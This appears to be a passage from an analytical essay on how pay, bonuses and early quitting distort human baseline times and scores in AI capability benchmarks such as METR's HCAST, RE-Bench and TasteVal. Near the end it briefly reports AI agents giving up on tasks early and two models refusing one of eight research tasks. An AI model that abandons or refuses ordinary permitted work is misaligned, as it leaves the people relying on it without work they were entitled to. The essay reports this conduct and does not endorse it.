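The experts also became more familiar with the task as they worked. TasteVal's software rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or broke the rules, and the rejection rate per proposed experiment was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. The experts had probably learned how to write the descriptions. They were also paid to read the research literature beforehand, so that less of their learning would happen during the task.

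Human scores varied widely even though everyone had the same budget. An average of three people attempted each task, which is too few to tell how much of the spread came from skill, effort or luck.

### Why contractors took longer than maintainers

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on four fixes to METR's own code. The maintainers also graded the contractors' work as they would any proposed change. A grade of 1 meant they could accept it as it was, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed changes first.

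| Fix | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Extra minutes | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting step that could not find a file | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 76 | 1 |
| Weights in a statistical calculation | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 | 0.25 |
| One part of a two-part issue | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 64 | 1 |
| Comments in ten Python files | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 | 0.75 |

These ratios don't measure effort, and they are an imperfect measure of speed. The work done in 113 minutes still needed changes, so finishing the job would have taken longer. The contractor on the two-part issue worked on a slightly different version of the problem.

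The contractors also lacked knowledge that the maintainers had. Kwa and colleagues quote them asking "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking versions of data files) and "what is bootstrapping again?" (a statistical method that resamples data). A newcomer has to understand ten files before adding comments to them, so a contractor who takes a long time over this task isn't necessarily bored or dragging it out.

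The contractors seem to have been slower than the maintainers mainly because they were unfamiliar with the code. They took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on every fix, and spending about 80 minutes getting to know the code each time would explain that. If low effort had been the main cause, their times should have been a roughly constant multiple of the maintainers' times, but the ratio ranged from 5.7 to 18.6.

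If so, the ratio would be much smaller on longer work. One part of the two-part issue took a maintainer 235 minutes. METR has no contractor time for it, but an extra 80 minutes would make a contractor only about a third slower. This is a guess from four fixes, three of which took the maintainer five minutes each.

Low effort could still have played a part. Under the formula, a contractor who spent 76 minutes learning the code and 5 minutes fixing the plotting step, all at full intensity, would take 81 minutes. A contractor who needed only 35.5 minutes to learn the code but worked at half intensity throughout would also take 81 minutes. To distinguish the two cases, METR would have to time contractors who already knew the repository, or offer different rewards to contractors who were equally new to it.

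## Whether higher pay produces better work

METR has published no experiment that offers its contractors different rewards for the same task, but economists, psychologists and software researchers have run many such experiments on other tasks.

The belief that higher pay produces better work rests on two claims: that pay raises effort, and that extra effort improves the result. The combined effect is a product:

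$$\frac{dQ}{dp} = \frac{de}{dp}\times\frac{dQ}{de}$$

Pay *p* affects the quality *Q* of the result through effort *e*, so paying more leaves quality unchanged if it doesn't change effort, or if the change in effort doesn't affect quality. In the web-text task, a bonus might persuade a baseliner to spend an evening reading another thousand documents, but the error falls only if the reading leads to a better filter.

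Higher pay can mean a higher hourly rate, which adds no extra reward for good work, or a bonus, which rewards good work directly. Most experiments vary the bonus, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a raise from $50 to $100 an hour.

### Experiments on short tasks

In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that offered people no, low or high performance-based pay. The most common result was no effect on average performance. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds, because small experiments can easily miss a real effect, and Camerer and Hogarth counted results instead of pooling them. They also drew largely on studies they already knew, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay.

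The table shows some of the comparisons they describe.

| Task | Reward for doing well | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling 28 accounting controls | None, or 10 cents per item plus $5 for each of the top five people | About three minutes longer | 9.8 items rose to 12.0 |
| Recognising the same controls in a new list | As above | As above | 15.8 items rose to 16.3 |
| Judgment problems | None, or $2.42 per correct answer | 4.2 minutes rose to 5.7 | Errors fell from 46% to 41% |
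| Remembering which noun went with a digit | 1 cent or 5 cents | Pupils widened more | 18% correct rose to 55% |
| Repeating four digits with 0 or 1 added to each | Lower or higher | Pupils widened more | No gain; 88% correct even at the lower reward |
| Predicting which students won honours | None, or 10 cents per prediction | Not measured | 66% correct fell to 63% |

Rewards raised effort wherever the researchers measured it, for example by pupil size, which increases when people concentrate. They improved results much less consistently. Someone who is already right 88% of the time has little room to improve, and looking at a list for longer does not help people much in recognising an item. In the honours task, people had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, but those offered a reward tended to abandon it for their own judgment, which was less accurate.

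Some tasks are too hard for effort to help. In one bidding problem where the best bid is extremely hard to work out, playing for real money did not improve people's bids. In the experiment on judgment problems, the reward cut the error rate from 44% to 21% among people who scored high on a test of picking out relevant detail, but did not reduce it among the others. The reward seems to have helped only those who already had the skill to use the extra time.

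Camerer and Hogarth use "cognitive capital" to mean the knowledge, methods and experience that a person brings to a task. They estimate that one session of earlier experience improves results about as much as doubling or tripling the reward. In some of the studies they cite, it improves results as much as raising the reward ten or even a hundred times. If anything similar holds for METR's contractors, who spent over an hour on fixes that took a maintainer five minutes, a paid morning with the code would speed them up more than a larger bonus.

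Pay also has a clearer effect on the amount of work than on its quality. Camerer and Hogarth summarise a separate analysis of 47 studies by Jenkins and colleagues. Of these, 41 measured output, usually in clerical work such as coding items or assembling toy construction kits, and most found that higher rewards increased it significantly. Only six measured quality, and they found weak effects. Another review, by Bonner, Young and Hastie, found essentially no benefit in problem-solving.

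The time a person takes to reach a target is similar to what the output studies measured, and a score after a fixed time is similar to what the quality studies measured. Bonuses are therefore more likely to shorten human times on HCAST's routine tasks than to raise human scores on RE-Bench, although many HCAST tasks also require problem-solving.

### The first bonus and the next one

Introducing a reward changed people's behaviour more often than increasing an existing one. Camerer and Hogarth see little reason to expect much from very large rewards, and note that multiplying the stakes by 2, 4 or 20 did not bring similar gains.

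METR's HCAST contractors already had large bonuses, so doubling those bonuses would probably do little. The TasteVal experts had a high hourly rate but no bonus for their score, which puts them in the "no reward" group by the standards of these experiments, so even a modest bonus might have some effect.

Students in a typical experiment have much less at stake than a researcher hired for their expertise. An expert may care about looking competent to the people running the benchmark, and may already be trying as hard as they reasonably can. Camerer and Hogarth make a similar point about volunteers, who tend to enjoy mental effort, so money adds less because their interest is already high.

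### A programming contest with random prizes

The experiment closest to machine learning research took place on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write the best solution to a client's problem. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, gave 1,040 TopCoder members ten days to write an algorithm for NASA that would choose the contents of a medical kit for space missions. The kit had to be small and light, but complete enough that a medical problem was unlikely to force the crew home. As in the web-text task, software scored each attempt, and participants could keep improving their solutions.

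Boudreau and Lakhani put participants in groups of 20 and offered a $1,000 prize to randomly chosen groups, which contained 44% of the participants. In some of these groups, individuals competed for shares of between $75 and $500. In others, four teams of five competed and the winners divided the money. Nobody knew beforehand whether their group would have a prize, so the prize could not influence who signed up.

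The prize added about nine hours of work per person among individuals and about ten among teams, compared with an average of 10.5 hours for all participants. People reported their own hours the day after the contest, so the figures are approximate. A $1,000 prize among 20 people averages $50 each, so the organisers paid about $5.50 for each extra hour. Participants evidently had other motives too. The best entry in the whole contest would win another $1,000 and an invitation to a Space Shuttle launch, and TopCoder publishes its members' rankings.

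Letting people work the way they preferred had as large an effect as the money in the individual contest. Participants who had chosen to compete alone worked 14.9 hours on average, compared with 6.6 for equally skilled people whom the researchers assigned to compete alone without asking them.

*From Crowds to Collaborators* (Boudreau, Gaule and colleagues, 2014) examined both hours worked and the quality of the algorithms, using 260 participants in 52 randomly formed teams. Members of the 24 teams offered a prize worked 12.5 hours on average, compared with 5.8 for members of teams without one. The difference in hours is evidence about effort, but not about the quality of the work.

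Part of that increase came from people who would otherwise have done nothing. The share who did any work rose from 39% to 54%. Among those who worked at all, the average rose from about 15 hours to about 23, or by 56%. This second figure is the more relevant one for baseliners, who have already agreed to do the task and get paid by the hour. (Boudreau and colleagues also describe the prize as having no effect on whether people took part, apparently because the effect is not significant once they allow for how many teammates were active.)

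Their published correlations make it possible to check whether the extra hours improved the algorithms. The correlation between having a prize and a team's total hours was 0.40, and the correlation between hours and the team's score was 0.69. If the prize affected the score only by making teams work longer, the correlation between prize and score should be about

$$0.40 \times 0.69 \approx 0.28$$

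The actual figure was 0.27, which implies that teams with a prize scored roughly 1,800 points more than teams without one. The average team scored 4,171.

These results are consistent with the idea that higher pay led teams to work more hours and that the extra hours improved their work, but there are three reasons for caution. With only 52 teams, a correlation of 0.27 falls just short of statistical significance. The teams with a prize also had somewhat higher skill ratings. Finally, hours were not randomly assigned, so some teams may have kept working because their solution was already going well.

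Boudreau and colleagues found that the prize did not significantly predict the score. Their analysis also controlled for skill, how varied the team's discussions were, and how much its members worked in concentrated bursts. Teams that put in more hours had more varied discussions and worked in more concentrated bursts, so controlling for these two factors would hide some of what the extra hours achieved.

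The prize did not make people communicate more with their teammates, and they sent about three messages each with or without it. The evidence that money made people work longer is much clearer than the evidence that it changed how they worked together.

For baseliners, it matters whether a bonus changes how long people work or how they work. On TopCoder, the clearest effect of a bonus was that programmers worked longer. RE-Bench fixes the hours, so a bonus there can only make people work more intensely. TasteVal experts could work longer, as the programmers did. On HCAST, a bonus that encourages people to persist can increase the measured human time.

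### Higher fees and bonuses for programmers

The TopCoder experiment compared a prize with no prize, while *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) compared two fees for the same job. The researchers posed as a start-up that had lost a developer and offered freelancers either €100 or €200, at random, to write the registration page of a social network. They also asked a random subset of the freelancers to store users' passwords securely. According to *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices*, a news article about the study, they approached 260 Java developers, of whom 49 accepted and 43 finished the job.

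The freelancers who got €200 produced more secure solutions than those who got €100, but the difference was not statistically significant (Sophos News, 2019). With 43 people divided among four conditions, about 11 in each, only a very large difference would have been significant. The fees also did not depend on whether the code was secure.

Freelancers seldom stored passwords securely unless the client asked them to. Even then, some had misconceptions or used outdated methods. Asking cost nothing and addressed a problem that a higher fee could not, since a programmer who does not think of security will not work on it even for more money.

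*A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation* (Bershadskyy et al., 2025) compared three ways of paying people to find bugs in a short program. The 67 participants, recruited at a German university, each had to mark the faulty lines. The researchers put three bugs in the program but did not tell participants how many there were.

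One group got a fixed payment. Another got a large bonus for finding every bug, but lost money for each minute spent and each line marked. The last group got €25 plus a bonus that depended on how many bugs the other people in their session found. The researchers scored the answers with the F1 measure, which counts both missed bugs and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of bugs found, *FP* the number of correct lines marked as faulty, and *FN* the number of bugs missed. Someone who finds one of the three bugs and marks two correct lines as faulty scores 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

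| Payment | Average time | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16 min 22 s | 0.26 |
| Bonus for all bugs, with charges for time and marked lines | 12 min 25 s | 0.16 |
| Bonus for other people's results | 20 min 39 s | 0.15 |

Bershadskyy et al. predicted that bonuses would improve the results, but the group on fixed pay did best. The differences in F1 were not significant, and the experiment was so small that it could reliably detect only very large ones. The difference in time between the two bonus groups was significant.

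People who lost money by the minute worked faster and missed more bugs. METR's speed bonus also rewards haste, but only if the work passes HCAST's checks. People whose bonus depended on others worked longest, though this could not increase their own pay. Bershadskyy et al. suggest they did so because of social pressure. The extra time did not produce better reviews, which is slight evidence that more effort does not always help.

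Participants earned €23.83 on average for about 16 minutes, or roughly €87 an hour, so low pay does not explain the poor scores. The task was hard. In a pilot, three more experienced people found only four of the nine bugs they could have found between them.

### Prizes for open-ended work

Rewards may work differently in research, which is more open-ended than finding bugs in a program. In experiments by Charness and Grieco, people did creative tasks either with set goals and constraints ("closed") or with no restrictions ("open"). Competing for money affected creativity in closed tasks but did not help in open ones. Telling people how they ranked against their peers helped in both.

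The evaluators' tasks fall somewhere between the two. Making a trading program run thirty times faster and reducing the error in the web-text task are both precise goals, but the baseliner is free to choose the method. Money may therefore help less with finding a new approach than with carrying out a familiar one.

A reward can even slow people down when a problem needs a new approach. Camerer and Hogarth describe two studies of puzzles that people can solve only by dropping their usual approach. People offered a reward took longer to find the answer, perhaps because they tried harder at the approach that did not work. In the web-text task, a baseliner anxious to win a prize might likewise keep adjusting a filter that no longer helps when the real problem is the mix of languages.

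Psychologists also debate whether pay makes people less interested in the work itself, an effect known as crowding out. Kim (2025) describes both sides in *Experimental examination of the incentive and sorting effects of pay-for-performance*. Some theories predict that pay and interest combine to produce better creative work, while cognitive evaluation theory predicts that rewards can undermine interest by making people feel controlled.

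The evidence on programmers does not suggest much crowding out. TopCoder participants without a prize worked for nearly six hours, so they must have found the problem interesting or the non-cash rewards attractive. Those offered a prize worked more than twice as long. Jenkins and colleagues found that interest in a task did not affect how strongly people responded to money. Crowding out is also less of a concern for baseliners because they already treat the task as paid work. Offering money to volunteers who maintain an open-source project would be a better test of crowding out.

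Very high stakes could also make people perform worse under pressure. Camerer and Hogarth cite professional basketball players, who score significantly fewer free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. None of the 74 experiments in their review used this kind of task, in which thinking about an automatic skill disrupts it. On an eight-hour HCAST task at $100 an hour, a baseliner could win $1,200 in bonuses. That is a lot of money, but a software professional is unlikely to freeze over it and would have plenty of time to recover from a nervous start.

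### When people can rely on AI

RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which gives a baseliner another way to save effort: accepting whatever the tool suggests. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, worked out when this makes financial sense. Suppose a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem oneself takes effort worth λ. A person who wants to earn as much as possible for their effort accepts the AI's answer when

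$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

*P*<sub>AI</sub> is the chance that the AI is right, and *P*<sub>H</sub> is the chance that the person would be. If a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1p, the last term is about 0.17. A person who would be right 70% of the time should then accept the AI's answer even if it is right only 54% of the time. The last term is smaller when the stakes are higher or the task is easier.

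Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with advice from an AI system. A third earned 6p for each correct answer. Another third earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the problem themselves. The rest earned 3p, plus 6p if they had solved it themselves when the AI system's confidence was low. People in every group could earn at most £1.80.

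| Bonus for solving the image oneself | Accepted AI's answer outright | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 6p on images where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses changed people's behaviour dramatically but changed their accuracy by about one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in accuracy were highly significant, but this probably overstates the certainty. The differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation, and comparing two groups of 60 people would not normally distinguish a difference that small from chance.

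On images where people tend to beat the AI system, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% with the bonus that depended on the system's confidence. With the bonus on every image, accuracy fell slightly, to 48.2%. That bonus also encouraged people to choose "solve" and then submit the AI's answer. Their answers matched the AI's 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches were presumably honest agreement, but several participants admitted to submitting the AI's answer for the money.

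If baseliners can use AI and accept an assistant's first suggestion, their score partly measures the assistant. A similar AI system will then seem to have reached human parity on a fixed-time score when it has mostly matched another AI system. TasteVal's rule against using AI to design experiments avoids this problem regardless of pay.

Researchers who study people working with AI often give little attention to the effects of pay. *Incentive-Tuning* covers 97 of these studies, of which 88 describe how they paid participants. In 41 of the 88, the researchers mention base pay but no bonus, and they usually do not explain how they chose the amount.

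### What to expect on machine learning tasks

None of these experiments used a machine learning research task, so any estimate of how much a bonus would improve a human baseline is an extrapolation. The experiments are more useful for predicting which parts of the work a bonus would affect.

Much of the web-text task is tedious. Baseliners have to read samples of spam in nine languages, check that a filter is not deleting good Zulu text, and watch a training run closely enough to cancel it when it fails. Camerer and Hogarth find that money helps most with this sort of work, where people otherwise lose concentration. Each experiment also returns a score, which should make a bonus more effective because people can see whether their extra effort is working.

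Deciding what to try next depends more on skill. The strongest TasteVal baseliners measured the variation between identical training runs. A researcher who does not think of doing this will not do it for an extra $500, just as the freelancers did not think of storing passwords securely. Advice or experience would help more.

The earlier formula for time to target makes it possible to compare a bonus with familiarity. Suppose a contractor needs two hours to learn the code and four hours to do the work, and works at 80% intensity. The task takes 6 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5 hours. A bonus that raises intensity to 90% cuts this to 6.7 hours, while prior knowledge of the code cuts it to five. (These numbers are invented, but the bonus would have to raise intensity above 100% to match the effect of familiarity.)

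For a fixed-time score, the effect of a bonus on the comparison between the AI system and the human baseline depends on how close the person already is to their best. A researcher with a good plan but little patience might improve a lot with a bonus. One who runs out of ideas five hours into an eight-hour task might spend the last three on small variations whatever the reward, and the comparison would hardly change.

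These predictions are less certain because the tasks are long. Most laboratory experiments last one to three hours, too short for people to learn much. Camerer and Hogarth acknowledge that their review may understate what incentives do in ordinary jobs, where people can take classes, seek advice or practise. A TasteVal expert who works for 67 hours has time to learn a new filtering method, and a bonus might persuade them to do so. The TopCoder programmers, who had ten days, responded much more strongly to money than people in most short experiments did.

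Baseliners would probably also respond less to higher pay than TopCoder participants did to a prize. They already earn an hourly rate, METR's contractors already had bonuses, and evaluators choose people who have shown they can do the work. TopCoder participants could choose to do nothing, and 61% of those without a prize did.

Higher pay may affect the spread of results more reliably than it affects the average. Camerer and Hogarth found that higher rewards often made people's results more alike, probably because fewer people gave careless answers. Suppose three baseliners finish the web-text task with errors of 3.2, 3.4 and 3.9, and with a bonus the third concentrates and reaches 3.6. The average improves from 3.5 to 3.4, but the best result is still 3.2. The bonus would then make a RE-Bench baseline, which is an average, harder for an AI system to match, but would not change a TasteVal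 baseline, which is the best attempt.

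## Early quitting and failed attempts

METR pays its completion bonus only to baseliners who reach the target, so someone who gets stuck has to decide whether the bonus is still worth the effort. Early quitting means ending an attempt before either succeeding or running out of time. The attempt is then censored, meaning evaluators know only that success would have taken longer than the time spent. A baseliner who gives up on the trading program after four hours might have needed another ten minutes, or might never have finished.

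### How many attempts failed

Kwa and colleagues give the number of human attempts in several places, and the totals disagree.

| Attempts counted | Total | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST and RE-Bench, main text | 558 | 286 | 51% |
| HCAST, appendix | about 460 | 286 | 62% |
| HCAST and RE-Bench, earlier version of the paper | 454 | 286 | 63% |
| Tasks lasting seconds, done by METR's staff | 249 | 236 | 95% |

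The paper does not explain the gap between 460 and 558. Its appendix mentions screening out attempts on tasks that the paper does not use and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, so the larger total may include about 100 screened-out attempts. Depending on which total is used, between 37% and 49% of the longer attempts produced no usable success.

Some of these people presumably submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time rather than quitting, but Kwa and colleagues publish no breakdown. They say a substantial fraction of the failures seemed to have causes that would not apply to an AI system. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were interrupted or got bored. Kwa and colleagues partly blame their own pay scheme. Because they designed it to maximize successful attempts, it rewarded people for guessing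 quickly or moving on early to a better-paying task.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI systems, and got about 1.5 hours. It should have been about eight hours, because METR paid for up to eight hours per task, and about half of the people who try a task that typically takes eight hours should finish it within that time.

About half the attempts failed on tasks with a recorded length of 1.5 hours. The baseliners could have stayed for another six and a half paid hours, so lack of time cannot explain the failures. Kwa and colleagues consider the success rate artificially low because so many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme. The recorded lengths may also be too short, since METR calculates them only from the people who succeeded.

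### When it pays to leave

A baseliner is paid $80 an hour, plus a $160 bonus for reaching the target on a task that takes four hours on average. For each further hour on the task, the baseliner earns an average of $80 plus $160 times the chance of succeeding in that hour. On a new task of the same length with a 60% chance of success, the baseliner would earn about $104 an hour on average, because the expected bonus of $96 is spread over four hours. The baseliner therefore earns more by switching to the new task once the chance of success on the current one falls below 15% an hour, because 15% of $160 is the $24 difference.

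This rule sets a fairly low threshold for continuing. A baseliner with a steady 15% chance of finishing each hour would need 6.7 more hours on average, so one who expects to finish the same afternoon should stay. The hours already spent don't affect the calculation.

In general, leaving pays when

$$q < \frac{P}{T}$$

where *q* is the hourly chance of success on the current task, *T* is that task's average length in hours and *P* is the chance of completing a new one. Neither the hourly rate nor the size of the completion bonus appears in the formula. If METR doubled every completion bonus, the current task would become more attractive, but so would the next one, and the threshold would stay at 15%.

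The speed bonus makes people leave sooner. Someone who has been stuck for hours has probably lost the chance of being fastest on this task but could still be fastest on the next. If they have a one-in-three chance of being fastest when they succeed, they would earn $120 an hour on average on the new task, and the threshold rises to 25%.

Hourly pay stops after eight hours, so an extra hour earns only a chance at the bonus. Our baseliner would then need a 65% chance of succeeding in the next hour to match the $104 from a new task, and few people who have been stuck for eight hours have a chance that high.

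The same reasoning applies to guessing. Another hour of checking is worth the time only if it raises the chance of being right by at least 15 percentage points, even though Kwa and colleagues name submitting too early as one of the few mistakes penalized on HCAST tasks. A baseliner who is 60% sure of an answer, and would be 70% sure after another hour, does better to submit now. METR records a fast success if the guess is right and leaves the attempt out of the average if it is wrong.

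### What averaging only the successes does

Suppose five people try a task. Three succeed, after 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two give up after 4 hours each. The successful times average 3 hours, or 2.9 with the geometric mean that METR uses. Neither figure includes the eight hours spent by the two who gave up, although each of them worked longer than the average without finishing.

Survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for something to happen, can use censored attempts, those that end before it happens. Its simplest model assumes a constant hazard rate, so the chance of the event in the next hour doesn't depend on how much time has passed, as in radioactive decay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this model to AI agents, treating their chance of failing as constant for each minute the task would take a human.

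For the five baseliners, let λ be the hourly rate of success. A person who succeeds at time *t* contributes λe<sup>−λt</sup> to the likelihood (how probable the model makes the data), and a person who stops at time *t* without success contributes e<sup>−λt</sup>. Multiplying all five gives

$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^{3}\, e^{-(2+3+4+4+4)\lambda} = \lambda^{3}\, e^{-17\lambda}$$

which is highest when λ is 3/17, or about 18% an hour. The average time to success is the inverse, 17/3, or about 5.7 hours. In other words, the model divides all the hours that anyone spent by the number of successes.

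For an AI system that completes half of such tasks, correcting the figure from 3 to 5.7 hours would nearly double its time horizon, which is about six months of progress at the rate that Kwa and colleagues measured. Correcting for dawdling that made everyone 25% slower would shorten the horizon by only about two months of progress.

The constant rate is only one possible assumption. Kwa and colleagues found that the times of successful attempts are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Fitting a log-normal curve to the same five attempts, with the two quitters counted as "more than four hours", raises the geometric mean by 28%, from 2.9 to about 3.7 hours. The constant-rate model nearly doubles the ordinary average. Five attempts are far too few to show which curve is right, and METR typically has about four per task.

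### When the correction goes too far

Both corrections assume that the people who quit could eventually have finished. This is wrong if, for example, the two quitters did not know CUDA and would have needed days to learn it. METR wants to know how long the task takes someone with the relevant skills, so the 3-hour average would then be the better estimate and 5.7 hours would be much too long. If only one of the two lacked the skills, leaving that person out gives 13/3, or about 4.3 hours.

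The correction can also be too small. A baseliner trying to maximize earnings leaves when the chance of success drops below 15% an hour, but the fitted model assumes an 18% chance for everyone. If the people who left were competent but stuck, their chance of success was lower than the model assumes, and the true average is longer than 5.7 hours. The correction works best when people stop for reasons unrelated to their progress, such as a phone call or boredom.

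If baseliners succeed often in the first four hours and rarely afterwards, they may be getting tired, or the capable ones may have finished already, and the timing of successes alone cannot show which. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in time horizon data. Earlier analyses had found that the failure rate per minute of human work seemed to decline on longer tasks, especially for people. But data from different tasks cannot show whether the rate changes within a task or the tasks themselves differ. Evaluators can separate these explanations for AI agents by running the same task repeatedly, but a person can attempt a task for the first time only once.

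### Why METR drops the failures

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for not accounting for failed attempts. Estimating how the chance of success on each task rises with time would take many more attempts, and METR had already spent more than $150,000 on human baselines. They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes do not apply to AI models. For example, a contractor may fail because they have never heard of a tool, whereas current models know most tools. In a 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR repeats the second reason and accepts that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths. As of March 2026, METR still listed accounting for failed baseliners among the changes it had not made.

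The principled reason is convincing when people fail because they lack expertise, but less convincing when they give up, because AI models also give up. Kwa and colleagues sorted a random sample of failed AI attempts by cause, and found that giving up too early explained 8 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 16 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. METR counts a failure against a model that gives up, but doesn't change the recorded length of a task when a person gives up.

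Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter and AI models look weaker. They expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. The bias could therefore also hide some of the growth in time horizons. If METR measures one-hour tasks correctly but records eight-hour tasks as five-hour ones, a system that progresses from one-hour to eight-hour tasks has doubled its time horizon three times, but METR will measure only 2.3 doublings.

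### Tasks that nobody finished

When every baseliner fails, METR has no successful time to average, so a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help. Fithian notes that experts estimated the lengths of about 66 (29%) of the 228 tasks in METR's current collection because human times were missing or invalid. Early quitting increases the number of such tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the baseliners' success rate on a 16-hour task at 22%, based on METR's fitted curve. At that rate, four independent attempts would all fail 37% of the time.

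Estimates of how long a task takes are somewhat less precise than measured times. METR calculated in March 2026 that 80% of individual successful times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of about four. By the same calculation, the geometric mean of two successes would usually fall within a factor of 2, and that of four within a factor of 1.6. Each person who quits leaves fewer times to average, which also makes the result noisier.

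When task lengths are noisy, the longest ones are often overestimates, so METR thinks most of its longest tasks are really shorter than recorded. Capping every length at eight hours reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. A more elaborate adjustment cut the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7.6, though METR regards that result as very uncertain. Dropping failures has the opposite effect, making long tasks look too short, and nobody knows which error is larger.

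### A task author's objections

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* was written by a contributor of one of the HCAST tasks, who distrusts the measured times because METR let baseliners drop tasks, mostly cut them off after eight hours, and averaged only the successful attempts. The essay gives an example of two tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. If METR obtains successful times for both, it will estimate about the same length for each.

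Because of the eight-hour cut-off, the only successes METR can observe on either task take between 1 and 8 hours. They average 4.5 hours, while the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. However, only 7% of people would finish the harder task within eight hours, so a group of four baseliners would all fail about 75% of the time. METR would then usually have to estimate the length of that task instead of measuring it from successful attempts.

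The contributor trusts the estimates even less. No baseliner completed the contributor's task, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester, a person who tries out a task before others use it. The contributor had to recruit and manage the playtester, and both earned more if the reported time was longer. The contributor was honest and trusted the playtester, but thought the arrangement gave contractors a reason to exaggerate. Something else went wrong, because METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

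Pay can therefore distort measured and estimated human times in opposite directions. Baseliners who quit early make measured tasks look shorter, while task authors who gain from high figures make estimated tasks, usually the hardest ones, look longer. The contributor worried that this could make AI progress look faster than it is, because the gap in human time between the easy and hard tasks that AI systems complete would look larger.

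The contributor tested this by repeating the analysis without the estimated tasks, and the trend barely changed. It still implied that AI systems would complete month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 if the trend started with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. This may be because METR had corrected the estimates well, or because AI systems at the time failed most of the estimated tasks whatever their recorded length, so errors in that length hardly mattered.

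If the second explanation is right, the test is out of date. AI time horizons were under two hours at the time, and the contributor warned that the estimates might matter more for later models. Horizons have since reached lengths for which METR has few measured times, and METR now says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Which way quitting pushes the comparison

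Dropping the people who quit makes AI look worse on a time-to-target measure. The recorded human time is then too short, so an AI system that completes the task gets credit for a shorter task than it actually did.

Quitting has the opposite effect if evaluators compare success rates, because every person who gives up lowers the human rate. Kwa and colleagues noted that AI models would pass a human time horizon of 1.5 hours within seven months. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a measure that compares success rates, the longest task on which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's baseliners. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours.

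This measure is extremely sensitive to how many people gave up. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a figure of more than 800,000 years for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model's success rate declined with task length at almost the same pace as the baseliners', so the two fitted curves come close to never crossing. If well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the figure would drop to 35.9 minutes.

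Counting abandoned attempts also makes AI look better on a fixed-time score. In one RE-Bench task, baseliners turn GPT-2 into a chatbot, and the score is the percentage of comparisons it wins against two other versions of GPT-2. In a hypothetical group of five, three baseliners work the full eight hours and reach 70%, 65% and 60%. The other two leave after three hours with 40% and 35%, but would have reached 55% and 50% if they had stayed.

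| Attempts included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All five, with the scores at which people stopped | 54% |
| All five, if everyone had stayed | 60% |
| Only the three who stayed | 65% |

An AI system that wins 57% of comparisons would beat the first average but not the other two. RE-Bench avoids this problem by using only attempts of seven to nine hours. In this example, however, that filter makes the human baseline too high, because the people who left were also the weaker ones. If strong baseliners left because they were confident they had already won the prize for the best score, the filter would make the baseline too low.

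### TasteVal's full-budget rule

Jaffe and Sherburn avoided most of these choices by requiring everyone to use the full GPU budget. Every human attempt therefore ended with a score after the same 40 hours of computing, so evaluators never had to guess how an attempt cut short would have turned out.

Work in the last hours can still improve the result. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 improved its chosen result after the first 30 GPU hours in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. If people could leave after 30 hours while the models had to continue, the comparison would favour the models.

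The AI coding agent that runs Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments also sometimes gave up in early tests, so they built software to restart it. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, much as METR treats human failures. When they scored every model and the experts on the same seven tasks, Opus 5.5's computing efficiency changed only from 2.30 to 2.25 times that of the experts.

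Even if the rule makes people stay, they may stop trying. An expert who runs out of patience after 20 GPU hours can use up the rest on one long training run and go home. This does little harm to the final score, since only the best attempt at each task counts.

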